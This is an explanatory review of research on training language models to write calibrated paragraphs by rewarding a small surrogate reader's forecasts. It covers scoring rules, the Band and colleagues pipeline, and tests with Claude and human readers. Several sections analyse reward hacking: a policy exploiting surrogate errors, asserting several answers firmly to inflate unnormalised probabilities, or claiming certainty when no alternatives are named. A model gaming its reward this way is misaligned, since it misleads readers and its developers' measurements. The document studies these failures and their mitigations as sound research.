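# Surrogate readers: training language models on predicted reader forecasts, and when the gains reach real readers

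## Forecast-based rewards and the reasons for replacing the reader

A surrogate reader is a model that predicts what a person, or a larger model standing in for a person, would believe after reading a text. Developers use one to train a language model to write informative text when having people read every draft is impractical. The language model in training, called the policy, writes a text. A reader uses the text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and a formula scores those probabilities against the true answer. That score is the reward, which training tries to increase.

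The reader in this loop can be a person, a simulated reader, or a surrogate reader. A simulated reader is a large general-purpose language model instructed to read and forecast as a person would. A surrogate reader is a smaller model that has learned to reproduce such forecasts with less compute. Training against a surrogate changes the text until the surrogate forecasts well, but only experiments with people can show whether people then forecast well too.

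### Scoring a reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) implemented the full training loop in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Their running example is a doctor who reads a clinical note written by a language model and later has to decide which condition the patient has. After reading, the doctor might put 20% on condition A and 80% on condition B. These probabilities are the forecast, and the doctor uses them to choose a treatment. If the note makes the doctor sure of the wrong condition, the patient gets the wrong treatment. A doctor who divides belief sensibly between the two conditions can be more cautious. Rewarding the model for the patient's recovery would be more direct, but it is hard to trace a recovery back to a paragraph. The forecast is made before treatment, and anyone who knows the true condition can score it.

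Band and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. A reader who finds two answers equally likely gives the true one 0.5 and scores −0.693. If the text raises that probability to 0.8, the score rises to −0.223. If the text lowers it to 0.2, the score falls to −1.609. A shift of 0.3 away from the truth therefore lowers the score by 0.916, while the same shift toward it adds only 0.470. The best possible score is 0, for complete confidence in the truth. A reader who gives the truth no chance scores minus infinity, so in practice programmers set a minimum probability.

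This lopsidedness makes bluffing a bad strategy. Suppose the policy's evidence favours an answer that turns out right in 70% of similar cases. A text that brings the reader to 0.99 scores −1.389 on average, because the penalty is so large in the 30% of cases where the answer is wrong. A text that brings the reader to 0.7 scores −0.611. Even a useless text that leaves the reader at 0.5 does better than the bluff, at −0.693. In general, if the answer is right with probability q and the reader gives it probability p, the average score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is highest when p equals q, the only point where its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero.

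A scoring rule is proper if its average is best when the forecast equals the true probability, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Many natural-looking formulas are not proper. Rewarding the policy with the probability that the reader put on the truth gives an average of 0.3 + 0.4p in the same example, which keeps rising until p = 1 and would train the policy to bluff. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. His answer, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better.

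The policy is scored on a probability that the reader picks, whereas in the classical theory forecasters pick their own. The best wording therefore depends on how the reader turns words into probabilities. If a reader takes "fairly sure" to mean 0.9 and the evidence supports only 0.7, training will push the policy towards weaker wording. This is the appeal of training with a reader, but it also means that the policy fits its wording to that particular reader.

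Forecasts are calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If one bin has 60 forecasts with 90% average confidence and 70% accuracy, and another has 40 forecasts with 60% average confidence and 55% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

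Forecasts can have a low ECE and still not be useful. Someone who gives 60% to every event in a set where 60% happen has an ECE of zero, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The logarithmic score is higher for forecasts that do. This forecaster averages −0.673, while one who gives half the events 90% and the other half 30%, with events happening at those rates, also has an ECE of zero but averages −0.468.

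### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on rewards for its own responses rather than on example answers, adjusting its parameters so that texts with higher rewards become more probable. In one common version, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per question in this way in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The method needs many rewards because every response must have one.

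When no formula can supply the reward, developers train a reward model to predict a human rating, choice or response, and use the prediction as the reward. A surrogate reader serves the same purpose, but it predicts a reader's forecast, which the scoring rule then turns into a reward.

Most such training also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the reward while keeping the policy close to this reference, usually the policy's own starting version. For each text, the penalty is a coefficient times the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference. Averaged over the policy's texts, that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.1, a text that has become ten times as probable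 incurs a penalty of 0.23, about half of what the policy gains by moving a reader's forecast from 0.5 to 0.8.

Turtel and colleagues left out the penalty. Their policy forecast real events and its reward came from the actual outcomes, so a penalty would only have reduced forecast quality to keep the policy close to the old model. A surrogate's forecasts, however, are approximations learned from texts of a certain kind. The penalty keeps the policy near such texts and so limits over-optimisation, in which the surrogate's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

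Even when the reward is exact, the choice of scoring rule can matter. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model under five strictly proper rules, all with the same ideal forecast. On new questions, the logarithmic score produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, while a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 0.5 produced 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's 0.110. Most of the comparison rests on a single training run per rule, so the exact order may not hold. Still, knowing that a rule is strictly proper tells us little about how close a finite amount of training will get to the ideal forecast.

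### What each kind of reader costs

Band and colleagues paid people $0.85 per reading and allowed a generous three minutes for each. Their reinforcement learning ran for 1,500 steps with 512 texts per step, or 768,000 readings. At the same pay and time per reading, human readers would have cost about $650,000 and taken 38,400 hours for a single run. Developers rarely do only one run, and Band and colleagues searched a wide range of settings before choosing theirs.

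Using a simulated reader avoids having to hire people and wait for their answers. Their simulated reader was Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, with one prompt to list the answers that a text offers and another to assign the probabilities. A full run would therefore have needed at least 1.5 million calls to an outside service, and each training step would have had to wait for the replies. Calls have since become much cheaper, so cost is now a weaker reason to replace the simulated reader, but the delay remains. A surrogate runs on the same machines as the policy and answers at once.

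Replacing human readers reduces fidelity, however. When pairs of crowdworkers read the same paragraph by the final model, their confidence ratings correlated at 0.886, while the correlation between crowdworkers and Claude was 0.626. The surrogate learned from Claude, so it can inherit Claude's departures from human reading and add errors of its own. Band and colleagues accepted this because they regard reading as fairly easy. If a paragraph lists the candidate answers with percentages, the reader only has to copy them.

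Another approach avoids readers altogether by having the policy state its own probability and scoring that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded a model for both correct answers and accurate confidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, against 0.37 for a model rewarded for correctness alone. Turtel and colleagues (2026), *AlphaBet* (2026), and Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, applied the approach to forecasts of events. Singh and colleagues found that a single outcome in American football was too noisy a target, so they rewarded agreement with past win rates instead. These methods calibrate the probability a model states, but they don't establish what a person will believe after reading a whole paragraph,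 which may contain a dozen claims and bear on questions nobody has asked yet.

### Earlier stand-ins for human judgement

Researchers used learned models to reduce the cost of human feedback before language-model assistants existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train game-playing programs and simulated robots on human judgement, but found direct feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds. A reward model learned to assign values to clips so that the difference in value predicted the contractor's choice, and the policy was trained on those values. People judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour, and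 between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough for a task. Contractors continued to compare clips during training, which stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, came closer to the surrogate reader. They trained a machine to present information so that people would decide well. Because they could not differentiate through a person's decision process, they fitted a small neural network, "h-hat", to people's decisions and optimised the presentations using that network. In each round of training, people made decisions based on the current presentations, the researchers refitted h-hat to those decisions, and the machine then adjusted its presentations to improve h-hat's decisions.

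In one experiment, each item was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions that formed an X or an O when seen from the right angle. A machine chose the angle, and 12 computer science students named the letter. They were right 68% of the time in the first round and 91% in the fifth. Practice may explain part of the rise, since the same students took part throughout. At some starting angles, a machine classifier was perfectly accurate while people could make out nothing, so optimising for a machine viewer with no tie to human perception would have stopped at those angles.

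The other human experiment used real loan records and about 6,000 decisions by online workers, with new workers in every round so that practice could not explain any improvement. An avatar's facial expression conveyed the machine's advice. Workers judged 57.5% of loans correctly without advice and 69% with the avatar after six rounds, while the machine alone scored 73%. This is decent evidence that optimising against a stand-in can improve real decisions, though other workers did almost exactly as well in this task with a plain numerical prediction.

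Hilgard and colleagues argue that their surrogate, h-hat, only has to predict which small change to the current display would help, not match people's responses to every possible display. It does need refitting as the displays change. Both requirements are harder to meet with text, because a paragraph can change in far more ways than a viewing angle can. Band and colleagues fitted their surrogate once, before reinforcement learning began, and did not correct it with new human or simulated readings during training.

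Other papers have used large models as the reader. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) rewards a long text by the share of prepared questions that a second model answers correctly from it. *LACIE* (2024) trained models to express confidence so that a listener model would accept their right answers and reject their wrong ones. In a later test, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and did not reject significantly more correct ones.

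### Three gaps and two failures

An improvement has to cross three gaps between the surrogate's score and everyday use.

**From the surrogate to the simulated reader.** The surrogate makes mistakes, and training favours texts for which those mistakes raise the reward. The surrogate can therefore be less accurate on the texts that training produces than on ordinary texts. This gap is easy to check by running the simulated reader on a sample of the finished texts.

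In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, and had six models simulate each person. When given the person's starting view, five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction, though average errors still ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on a five-step scale. The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and could not predict which comments people would find convincing. The last failure is the most worrying for training, because a reward is mainly a way to rank texts. However, opinions on basic income are harder to simulate than forecasts based on a paragraph full of percentages. The survey of earlier research in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) gives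 slightly more reason for hope. It reports that models often recover the direction of an experimental effect but distort its size, and that fine-tuning can improve their predictions.

Band and colleagues told their crowdworkers to ignore what they already knew and to take the paragraph literally. Those instructions are sensible for measuring what a text conveys, but ordinary users skim, bring their own beliefs and choose their own questions. Experiments seldom measure this gap between study participants and ordinary users.

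Transfer can fail in two ways that need different remedies. One is that the reader's response does not improve. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and assigned most of them a language model to consult. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation they mentioned one in at least about two thirds of cases, but the people using them listed one in fewer than 34.5%, worse than a control group that mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. Simulated users did better than real users, and their results only weakly predicted those of real users.

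In the other failure, readers respond as intended, by growing more confident, approving more or clicking more, but their beliefs become no more accurate and their decisions no better. A reward based on approval or persuasion allows this because it doesn't depend on the facts. A forecast-based reward is less vulnerable because it scores the reader's belief against the true answer, but this protection covers only the questions used in training. Band and colleagues used trivia questions in training as a substitute for the questions people face when they make decisions, so a policy could leave readers well calibrated about trivia without helping them understand their own affairs.

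## How a surrogate reader was built to train calibrated paragraphs

Band and colleagues began with Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. When such a model lacks the facts, it tends to invent an answer and state it with full confidence. Researchers already knew how to calibrate models that give a short answer or pick from a fixed list, because each answer comes with a probability that they can adjust. A paragraph makes many claims and has no single probability to adjust, so Band and colleagues instead calibrated the forecast that a reader makes from it.

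### What linguistic calibration guarantees

Under their definition, a language model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts that reader makes after reading the model's texts are calibrated. The definition depends on the reader because a word like "likely" can be calibrated for one person and overconfident for another.

Calibration has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest, distribution calibration, applies to the whole forecast. Among cases where the reader puts 60% on condition A, 30% on B and 10% on C, the truth should be A in 60%, B in 30% and C in 10%. Confidence calibration, which expected calibration error (ECE) measures, applies this requirement only to the reader's top answer.

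Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) linked calibration to decisions in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. They proved that people who choose the best action according to a calibrated forecast can work out their average loss in advance. These people also do at least as well as they would by following a rule designed for someone with different losses. The version of calibration determines how many kinds of decision these guarantees cover.

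Confidence calibration is enough for deciding whether to answer or say "I don't know". Suppose a reader loses 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.25 for abstaining and nothing for a right answer. The reader should answer whenever confidence is above 0.75. A calibrated reader who is 90% sure expects to lose 0.1 points on average and actually loses that much. If a text makes the reader 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, the reader still expects to lose 0.1 but loses 0.4 on average, which is worse than abstaining. Confidence calibration does not ensure that expected and actual losses match for a doctor who must also weigh the second most likely condition because it is deadly. That doctor needs distribution calibration, which Band and colleagues admit is very difficult to achieve in practice.

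As the previous section showed, a calibrated forecast can still omit useful information, and this can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the losses are the same as before and the model's top answer is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, but every paragraph states it with 60% confidence. The reader always abstains and loses 0.25. If the paragraphs distinguished the two halves, the reader could answer the first half, losing 0.1 on average, and abstain on the second, for an overall average loss of 0.175. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls this kind of loss grouping regret and points out that much of the literature on calibration and decisions omits it. The logarithmic score does include it, so Band and colleagues trained for something more demanding than a low ECE.

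The guarantee also assumes that the text does not affect the true answer. This holds for trivia and most diagnoses, but it would fail if enough of a bank's depositors read a paragraph about whether the bank will collapse.

### Teaching the model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning makes some of a policy's texts more common, so the policy must produce useful texts at least occasionally before this training starts. Llama 2 rarely hedges without prompting, so Band and colleagues first gave it ordinary training on examples, a step they call summary distillation.

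Claude turned each question in TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with answers, into a request for a paragraph, such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is." The request leaves out the answer, but a good paragraph will contain it, so the original question can later test what a reader has learned.

For each of 10,000 questions, Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs, following a prompt with eight fact-checked examples. The paragraphs mostly agree if the model has learned the answer and differ if it hasn't. Claude then merged the eight into one paragraph, giving each claim a confidence that reflected how often it appeared, so an answer found in six of the eight would get about 75%. Claude expressed confidence in a mix of percentages and phrases like "I am certain". Finally, Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 on each request paired with its merged paragraph,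 so that it would write such a paragraph in one attempt.

Agreement among drafts is a useful measure of a model's own uncertainty, but it is only indirect evidence of truth. A model that repeats the same misconception eight times will state it with certainty. The model also loses some calibration when it learns to imitate the merged summaries. With Claude as the reader, the summaries had an ECE of 0.112, while the trained model's paragraphs had an ECE of 0.166. The second stage addresses both problems by comparing the reader's forecast with the real answer.

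### Why the surrogate has two parts

In the second stage, the policy writes a paragraph, a reader forecasts the answer to the hidden question, and the forecast's logarithmic score becomes the reward. Band and colleagues divided the surrogate reader's job between two models. A standard classifier would suit the job poorly because it needs one output for every possible answer, and the answer to a trivia question can be almost any short text.

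The first, ExtractAnswers, takes the question and the paragraph and lists the answers the paragraph offers, such as "Sushi; Sashimi; Nigiri". The second, ForecastProbs, runs once for each listed answer. It takes the question, the paragraph and that answer, and returns a probability between 0 and 1. The answers and their probabilities make up the surrogate's forecast, and any answer not on the list gets a probability of zero.

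ExtractAnswers is a version of RedPajama 3B, an open model with three billion parameters. Band and colleagues chose the smaller model over Llama 2 7B to save memory, because their eight GPUs also had to hold the policy, a frozen copy of the policy for the KL penalty, a value model that predicts rewards, and ForecastProbs.

ForecastProbs is a Llama 2 7B model initialized with the weights the policy had after summary distillation. Building the judge from the policy goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where Ziegler and colleagues did it because a reward model needs to understand language. Here, the policy had also already been trained on thousands of hedged paragraphs, though Band and colleagues don't report how much that helped.

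The two models were trained on another 20,000 TriviaQA questions. For each question, the starting policy wrote a paragraph and Claude 2.0 read it, instructed to ignore any prior knowledge of the answer. Claude's list of answers was the target for ExtractAnswers, and its probability for each answer was a target for ForecastProbs. Band and colleagues also added an example for the true answer, whether or not the paragraph mentioned it. Without such examples, ForecastProbs might never be trained on correct answers that the paragraph omitted. It could then use its own knowledge of trivia to assign them probabilities, which would reward the policy for information it never gave the reader.

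The training loss for ForecastProbs has the same mathematical form as the logarithmic score. If Claude gave an answer a 70% probability, the loss is lowest when ForecastProbs also gives it 70%. The surrogate therefore learns to copy Claude's probabilities, and the answer's correctness does not enter the calculation until the reward.

Training of this kind doesn't always need a surrogate. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes notes that a second, frozen model uses to make later decisions. Each note's score is the average log-probability that the second model gives to the correct actions at up to 12 later decision points. Developers can read these probabilities directly from the second model, which is also the notes' real user. Band and colleagues used a simulated reader in place of people, and they couldn't read its probabilities directly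 because it ran on an outside service.

### Making the probabilities add up

ForecastProbs estimates each candidate answer's probability separately, so the probabilities need not sum to one. The reward is a logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability of the true answer. It penalizes overconfidence because a higher probability for one answer normally leaves less for the others. If the probabilities are independent, a paragraph can raise all of them at once and earn a higher reward whichever answer is true.

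Suppose the true probabilities of two answers are 0.7 and 0.3. An honest forecast scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or −0.611, on average. A forecast that gives both answers a probability of 1 scores 0, the highest possible score. The policy doesn't set these probabilities, but it could learn to write a paragraph that firmly asserts one answer in its second sentence and the other in its fifth, and a surrogate that checks one answer at a time might give both a high probability.

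Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of λ times the distance between the sum of the probabilities and 1. They set the weight λ to 5. The table shows the average reward in the same example for different values of λ.

| Probabilities given to the two answers | No penalty | Weight 0.8 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (honest) | −0.611 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| 0.875 and 0.375 (both a quarter too high) | −0.388 | −0.588 | −1.638 |
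| 1 and 1 | 0 | −0.800 | −5 |

A weight of 0.8 stops the most blatant cheat, but a moderately inflated forecast still scores higher than the honest one. With a weight of 5, the honest forecast scores highest by a wide margin.

Band and colleagues prove that any weight above 1 makes the reward strictly proper, even against forecasts that don't add up to one. Write p for the true probability of each answer, f for its probability in some other forecast and S for the sum of that forecast's probabilities. The honest forecast beats the other one by

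Σ p ln(p/f) + λ|1 − S|.

If S is 1, the penalty disappears and the first term is positive unless the two forecasts are identical, which is the standard result for the logarithmic score. For other values of S, the log-sum inequality shows that the first term is at least −ln S. When S is below 1, both −ln S and the penalty are positive. When S is above 1, inflating the forecast can gain at most ln S and adds a penalty of λ(S − 1). Since ln S is smaller than S − 1, the penalty exceeds the gain for any weight λ above 1.

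The proof allows a forecast to cover every possible answer, but the surrogate's forecast covers only the answers that the paragraph names. In the code, a true answer with a probability of zero is treated as having 0.0001, which scores −9.21. If the policy's favourite answer is right 70% of the time and the policy cannot name any other plausible answer, the score is −9.21 whenever the favourite is wrong, so the stated percentage affects the score only when the favourite is right. The policy then scores best by claiming certainty, which averages −2.76. Stating an honest 70% and leaving the rest unassigned averages −3.01, and the penalty lowers that to −4.51.

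Honesty raises the reward only if the paragraph names alternatives that sometimes turn out to be right. The finished model's paragraphs often offer alternatives. One about the gene most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease gives 70% to HEXA, the correct answer, and 30% to another gene, GAA. Band and colleagues do not discuss what happens when the policy has no plausible alternative, and it would be useful to know how often that happened with their model.

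### The training run

Band and colleagues trained the policy on 40,000 questions that neither it nor the surrogate had seen before. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They ran 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or about 19 paragraphs per question. They set the KL coefficient to 0.1 after trying a wide range of values.

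Band and colleagues took their code from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project in which an overlapping group built a cheap simulator for research on human feedback. *AlpacaFarm* ran PPO for 390 steps, with KL coefficients of 0.02 for rewards learned from people and 0.002 for rewards learned from simulated annotators, and performance typically peaked very early. Band and colleagues trained for nearly four times as many steps with a larger coefficient. The coefficients aren't directly comparable because the right value depends on the scale of the reward, but a longer run gives a policy more time to exploit a surrogate's mistakes.

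Such mistakes lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed. Band and colleagues added a constant of 5 to every reward. They report that this reduced reward hacking, and that the constant and the penalty weight of 5 together worked well to prevent it. They describe no hacked paragraphs and do not explain why the constant helped. Adding the same number to two rewards cannot change which is higher, so any benefit must come from how the algorithm handles rewards in practice. In a similar system, the constant would therefore be a setting to test.

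Band and colleagues chose the final model in two stages. They saved a copy of the policy every 20 training steps, for a total of 75, and measured each copy's reward from the surrogate on 1,000 held-out questions. Claude then read paragraphs from the five copies with the highest rewards on another 1,000 questions. The researchers kept the copy with the lowest ECE. They could not use the logarithmic score in this second test because Claude sometimes assigns the true answer zero probability, which makes the score infinitely bad.

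Bringing Claude back at the end was sensible, since a policy can exploit a flaw in the surrogate that Claude doesn't share. But the surrogate still chose the shortlist. If the policy had begun to exploit such a flaw halfway through the run, later copies would probably have earned the highest rewards, and Claude would never have tested the better early ones. Testing every tenth copy with Claude would have avoided this with little extra work.

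Having people read all of the run's 768,000 paragraphs would have cost about $650,000 and taken 38,400 hours, as the previous section calculated. Training the surrogate required Claude to read only 20,000 paragraphs, and Band and colleagues could reuse the surrogate for every setting they tried. At the crowdworkers' rate, people could have read those 20,000 paragraphs for $17,000 in 1,000 hours. That is probably an underestimate, because training the surrogate requires a probability for every answer, and the crowdworkers reported only their confidence in the top answer and whether it was correct. Even so, a well-funded laboratory could probably train a surrogate directly on human readers, which would remove Claude's quirks.

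### How easy is reading?

Band and colleagues justify the approach by claiming that reading "is not a fundamentally hard task". A surrogate reader needs far less knowledge than the policy. If the question is who wrote a novel, the reader only has to identify which authors the paragraph names and how strongly it supports each one, without knowing the answer itself.

In one of the best examples, the trained model is asked for a paragraph on the famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. It gives a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to another book. A surrogate reader can copy its forecast from such a list. A reward model that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer has a much harder job, because it must capture taste, relevance and accuracy in one number.

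Confidence is harder to read when it is expressed in words. The same model also writes sentences such as "I am fairly confident" and "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers assign different probabilities to the same expression, and that several expressions often interact within one statement. It represents the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of values across readers. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) does the same for single phrases such as "maybe" and "likely".

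A surrogate that copies one simulated reader doesn't measure how much this disagreement lowers the average score. Suppose a claim is right 75% of the time and the paragraph uses the word "probably". If half the audience reads that as 0.6 and the other half as 0.9, their scores average −0.633. A percentage that everyone reads as 0.75 would average −0.562. If Claude reads "probably" as 0.75, the surrogate gives the word and the number the same score, so training doesn't favor the number.

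The agreement figures suggest that people found the paragraphs fairly easy to read, but that they had to do more than copy stated percentages. For paragraphs from a comparison model that never hedged, confidence ratings by crowdworkers and Claude correlated at 0.993, since almost everyone took the text to be certain. The correlation was 0.626 for the final model's hedged paragraphs, and it should have been much higher if every relevant statement in them had been a clear percentage. Agreement between pairs of crowdworkers seems to have improved during reinforcement learning, from 0.719 for the starting policy's paragraphs to 0.886 for the final model's. This could mean that training led the policy to use clearer wording, although each figure comes from only about 50 paragraphs.

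Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's confidence statements are unambiguous, and they leave the interpretation of vaguer ones to future work. They also give no figure for how closely the surrogate matched Claude, so the main evidence for the claim that reading is easy is that paragraphs trained against the surrogate improved the forecasts of both Claude and human readers. The surrogate was good enough for this task, but the paper does not show how much worse it could have been before the method failed.

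### What the surrogate had never read

Every paragraph in the surrogate's training data came from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning then changed the policy, so the surrogate had to score paragraphs from a policy whose writing it had not been trained on.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this matters even when there is plenty of data. A reward model that can't match human judgement perfectly will make errors on some texts. Training concentrates those errors on texts that the starting policy seldom writes, because they add least to the training loss there. As the policy changes, those texts may become common. The best reward model for the old texts is then no longer the best for the new ones, and collecting more of the old texts does not help.

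Training can amplify small flaws in the surrogate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the surrogate overrates an odd phrasing that appears in 1% of the starting policy's paragraphs. At that rate the error barely affects the surrogate's average accuracy. But training favours paragraphs with high rewards, so the phrasing could spread to 20% of the policy's paragraphs. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a text that has become 20 times as probable incurs a penalty of 0.30. If the surrogate reads the phrasing as 0.7 when a person would read it as 0.5, the policy gains 0.34, more than the penalty. The penalty therefore limits small errors better than large ones.

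The most direct remedy is to collect new readings during training and refit the surrogate. Ziegler and colleagues included periodic retraining in one version of their method in 2019. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without new readings. They reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to texts that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. In their experiments with summaries and chatbot answers, this produced better policies than standard training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses during training, and reports faster learning and better results on new prompts.

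Band and colleagues relied on the KL penalty and the final check with Claude, but their first training stage probably helped too. The starting policy already wrote hedged paragraphs full of percentages, so the surrogate was trained on the kind of text that reinforcement learning would produce, even if the numbers and candidate answers later changed. If they had trained the surrogate on Llama 2's ordinary, confident paragraphs, phrases like "70% likelihood" would have first appeared in its input during reinforcement learning.

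Some evidence suggests that a frozen judge can stay calibrated as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it with a larger model's probability that each answer was correct. They calibrated this judge on 1,024 answers from other models and then froze it. Over 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074, and they found no sign of reward hacking. But in a separate run on problems that the policy had mostly failed before training, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. A judge that is well calibrated overall can therefore still be overconfident where the policy is weakest. Training also lasted only 100 steps, and judging mathematics is a different task from reading a paragraph. Band and colleagues could still have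 run a similar check by sending Claude a sample of the policy's paragraphs every hundred steps and comparing its forecasts with the surrogate's.

Even a surrogate that agreed perfectly with Claude might not predict real readers, because a simulated reader can be unrealistically easy to imitate. In *AlpacaFarm*, a single GPT-4 annotator was much more consistent than human annotators, and reward models learned to predict it so well that over-optimisation hardly appeared. When Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the simulated judgements at random, over-optimisation appeared much as it does with human annotators. Claude reads at a setting that allows little randomness, so it is similarly consistent. The danger is smaller for percentages than for preferences, since people vary less in how they read a number than in which answer they like. With vaguer wording, a surrogate and a simulated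 reader could agree throughout training while real readers drew different conclusions.

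## Whether the calibrated paragraphs helped human readers

Band and colleagues gave the final model's paragraphs to Claude and to crowdworkers. The surrogate had learned to imitate Claude's forecasts, while the crowdworkers had played no part in training. Claude read paragraphs on all 11,313 questions in the TriviaQA test set, and the crowdworkers read paragraphs on a random 1,008 of those questions.

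Both also read paragraphs from two other models built on Llama 2 7B. One was the starting policy, which had gone through summary distillation but not reinforcement learning. The other was a baseline trained for factual accuracy on TriviaQA. Its reward was a reward model's estimate of whether the paragraph gave the right answer, so it got no reward for hedging.

| Model | Accuracy with Claude | ECE with Claude | Accuracy with people | ECE with people |
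|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality baseline | 63.3% (62.4–64.2) | 0.367 (0.358–0.376) | 59.6% (56.7–62.6) | 0.404 (0.374–0.434) |
| Starting policy | 61.0% (60.1–61.9) | 0.166 (0.158–0.176) | 57.4% (54.4–60.5) | 0.163 (0.135–0.192) |
| Final model | 64.7% (63.9–65.6) | 0.108 (0.101–0.117) | 60.1% (57.1–63.2) | 0.116 (0.091–0.145) |

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

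### What reinforcement learning added

The baseline has such a high ECE because it never hedged. People took almost all of its answers to be certain, and for Claude, Band and colleagues set the confidence to 1. When confidence is 1, ECE equals the error rate, which was 0.404 because people marked 59.6% of the baseline's answers right. Almost any hedging would have lowered the ECE.

The starting policy already hedged before any training against the surrogate, and this explains most of the improvement over the baseline. People's ECE was 0.241 lower with the starting policy than with the baseline, and 0.288 lower with the final model. Reinforcement learning accounts for the remaining 0.047, the fall from 0.163 to 0.116.

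People's calibration probably improved, though by an uncertain amount, even though the intervals around those two figures overlap slightly, between 0.135 and 0.145. If the two sets of readings are treated as independent, the widths of those intervals imply a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.008 to 0.086. With Claude, ECE fell by 0.058, so the best estimate is that about four fifths of the gain transferred to people, but the data would also fit a much smaller share, or all of it. The intervals reflect only the choice of test questions, and a second training run might have given a different result.

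The final model's top answers were also right more often than the starting policy's, by 3.8 percentage points with Claude and 2.7 with people, although the difference for people could be chance. Better answers can lower ECE even if the policy expresses confidence as before. If readers are overconfident throughout and their answers become right three points more often, ECE falls by 0.03 even if no percentage changes. This is a legitimate gain, because the logarithmic score rewards knowledge as well as honesty, but some of the fall in ECE may come from better answers rather than from wording.

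Reinforcement learning may also have lowered the ECE by making paragraphs that offered no answer rarer. In the tests with Claude, Band and colleagues counted each of these as a wrong answer given with full confidence, though they say such paragraphs are rare.

### Questions further from the training data

Band and colleagues then tried the models on other material, with Claude as the only reader. The Jeopardy dataset contains clues from the quiz show, reworded by Claude as direct questions. SciQ contains science exam questions, from elementary school to introductory college level, and BioASQ contains questions by biomedical experts. The models also wrote short biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, which they had not been trained to do.

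| Test | Baseline ECE | Starting policy ECE | Final model ECE | Final model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 | 65.7% |
| SciQ | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 | 56.9% |
| BioASQ | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 | 38.9% |
| Biographies | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 46.8% |

Reinforcement learning lowered ECE on all four tests, and on each one the intervals for the starting policy and the final model are clearly separate. The reduction was smaller on material less like trivia. ECE fell by 46% on Jeopardy, which closely resembles TriviaQA, but by only 12% on BioASQ and the biographies.

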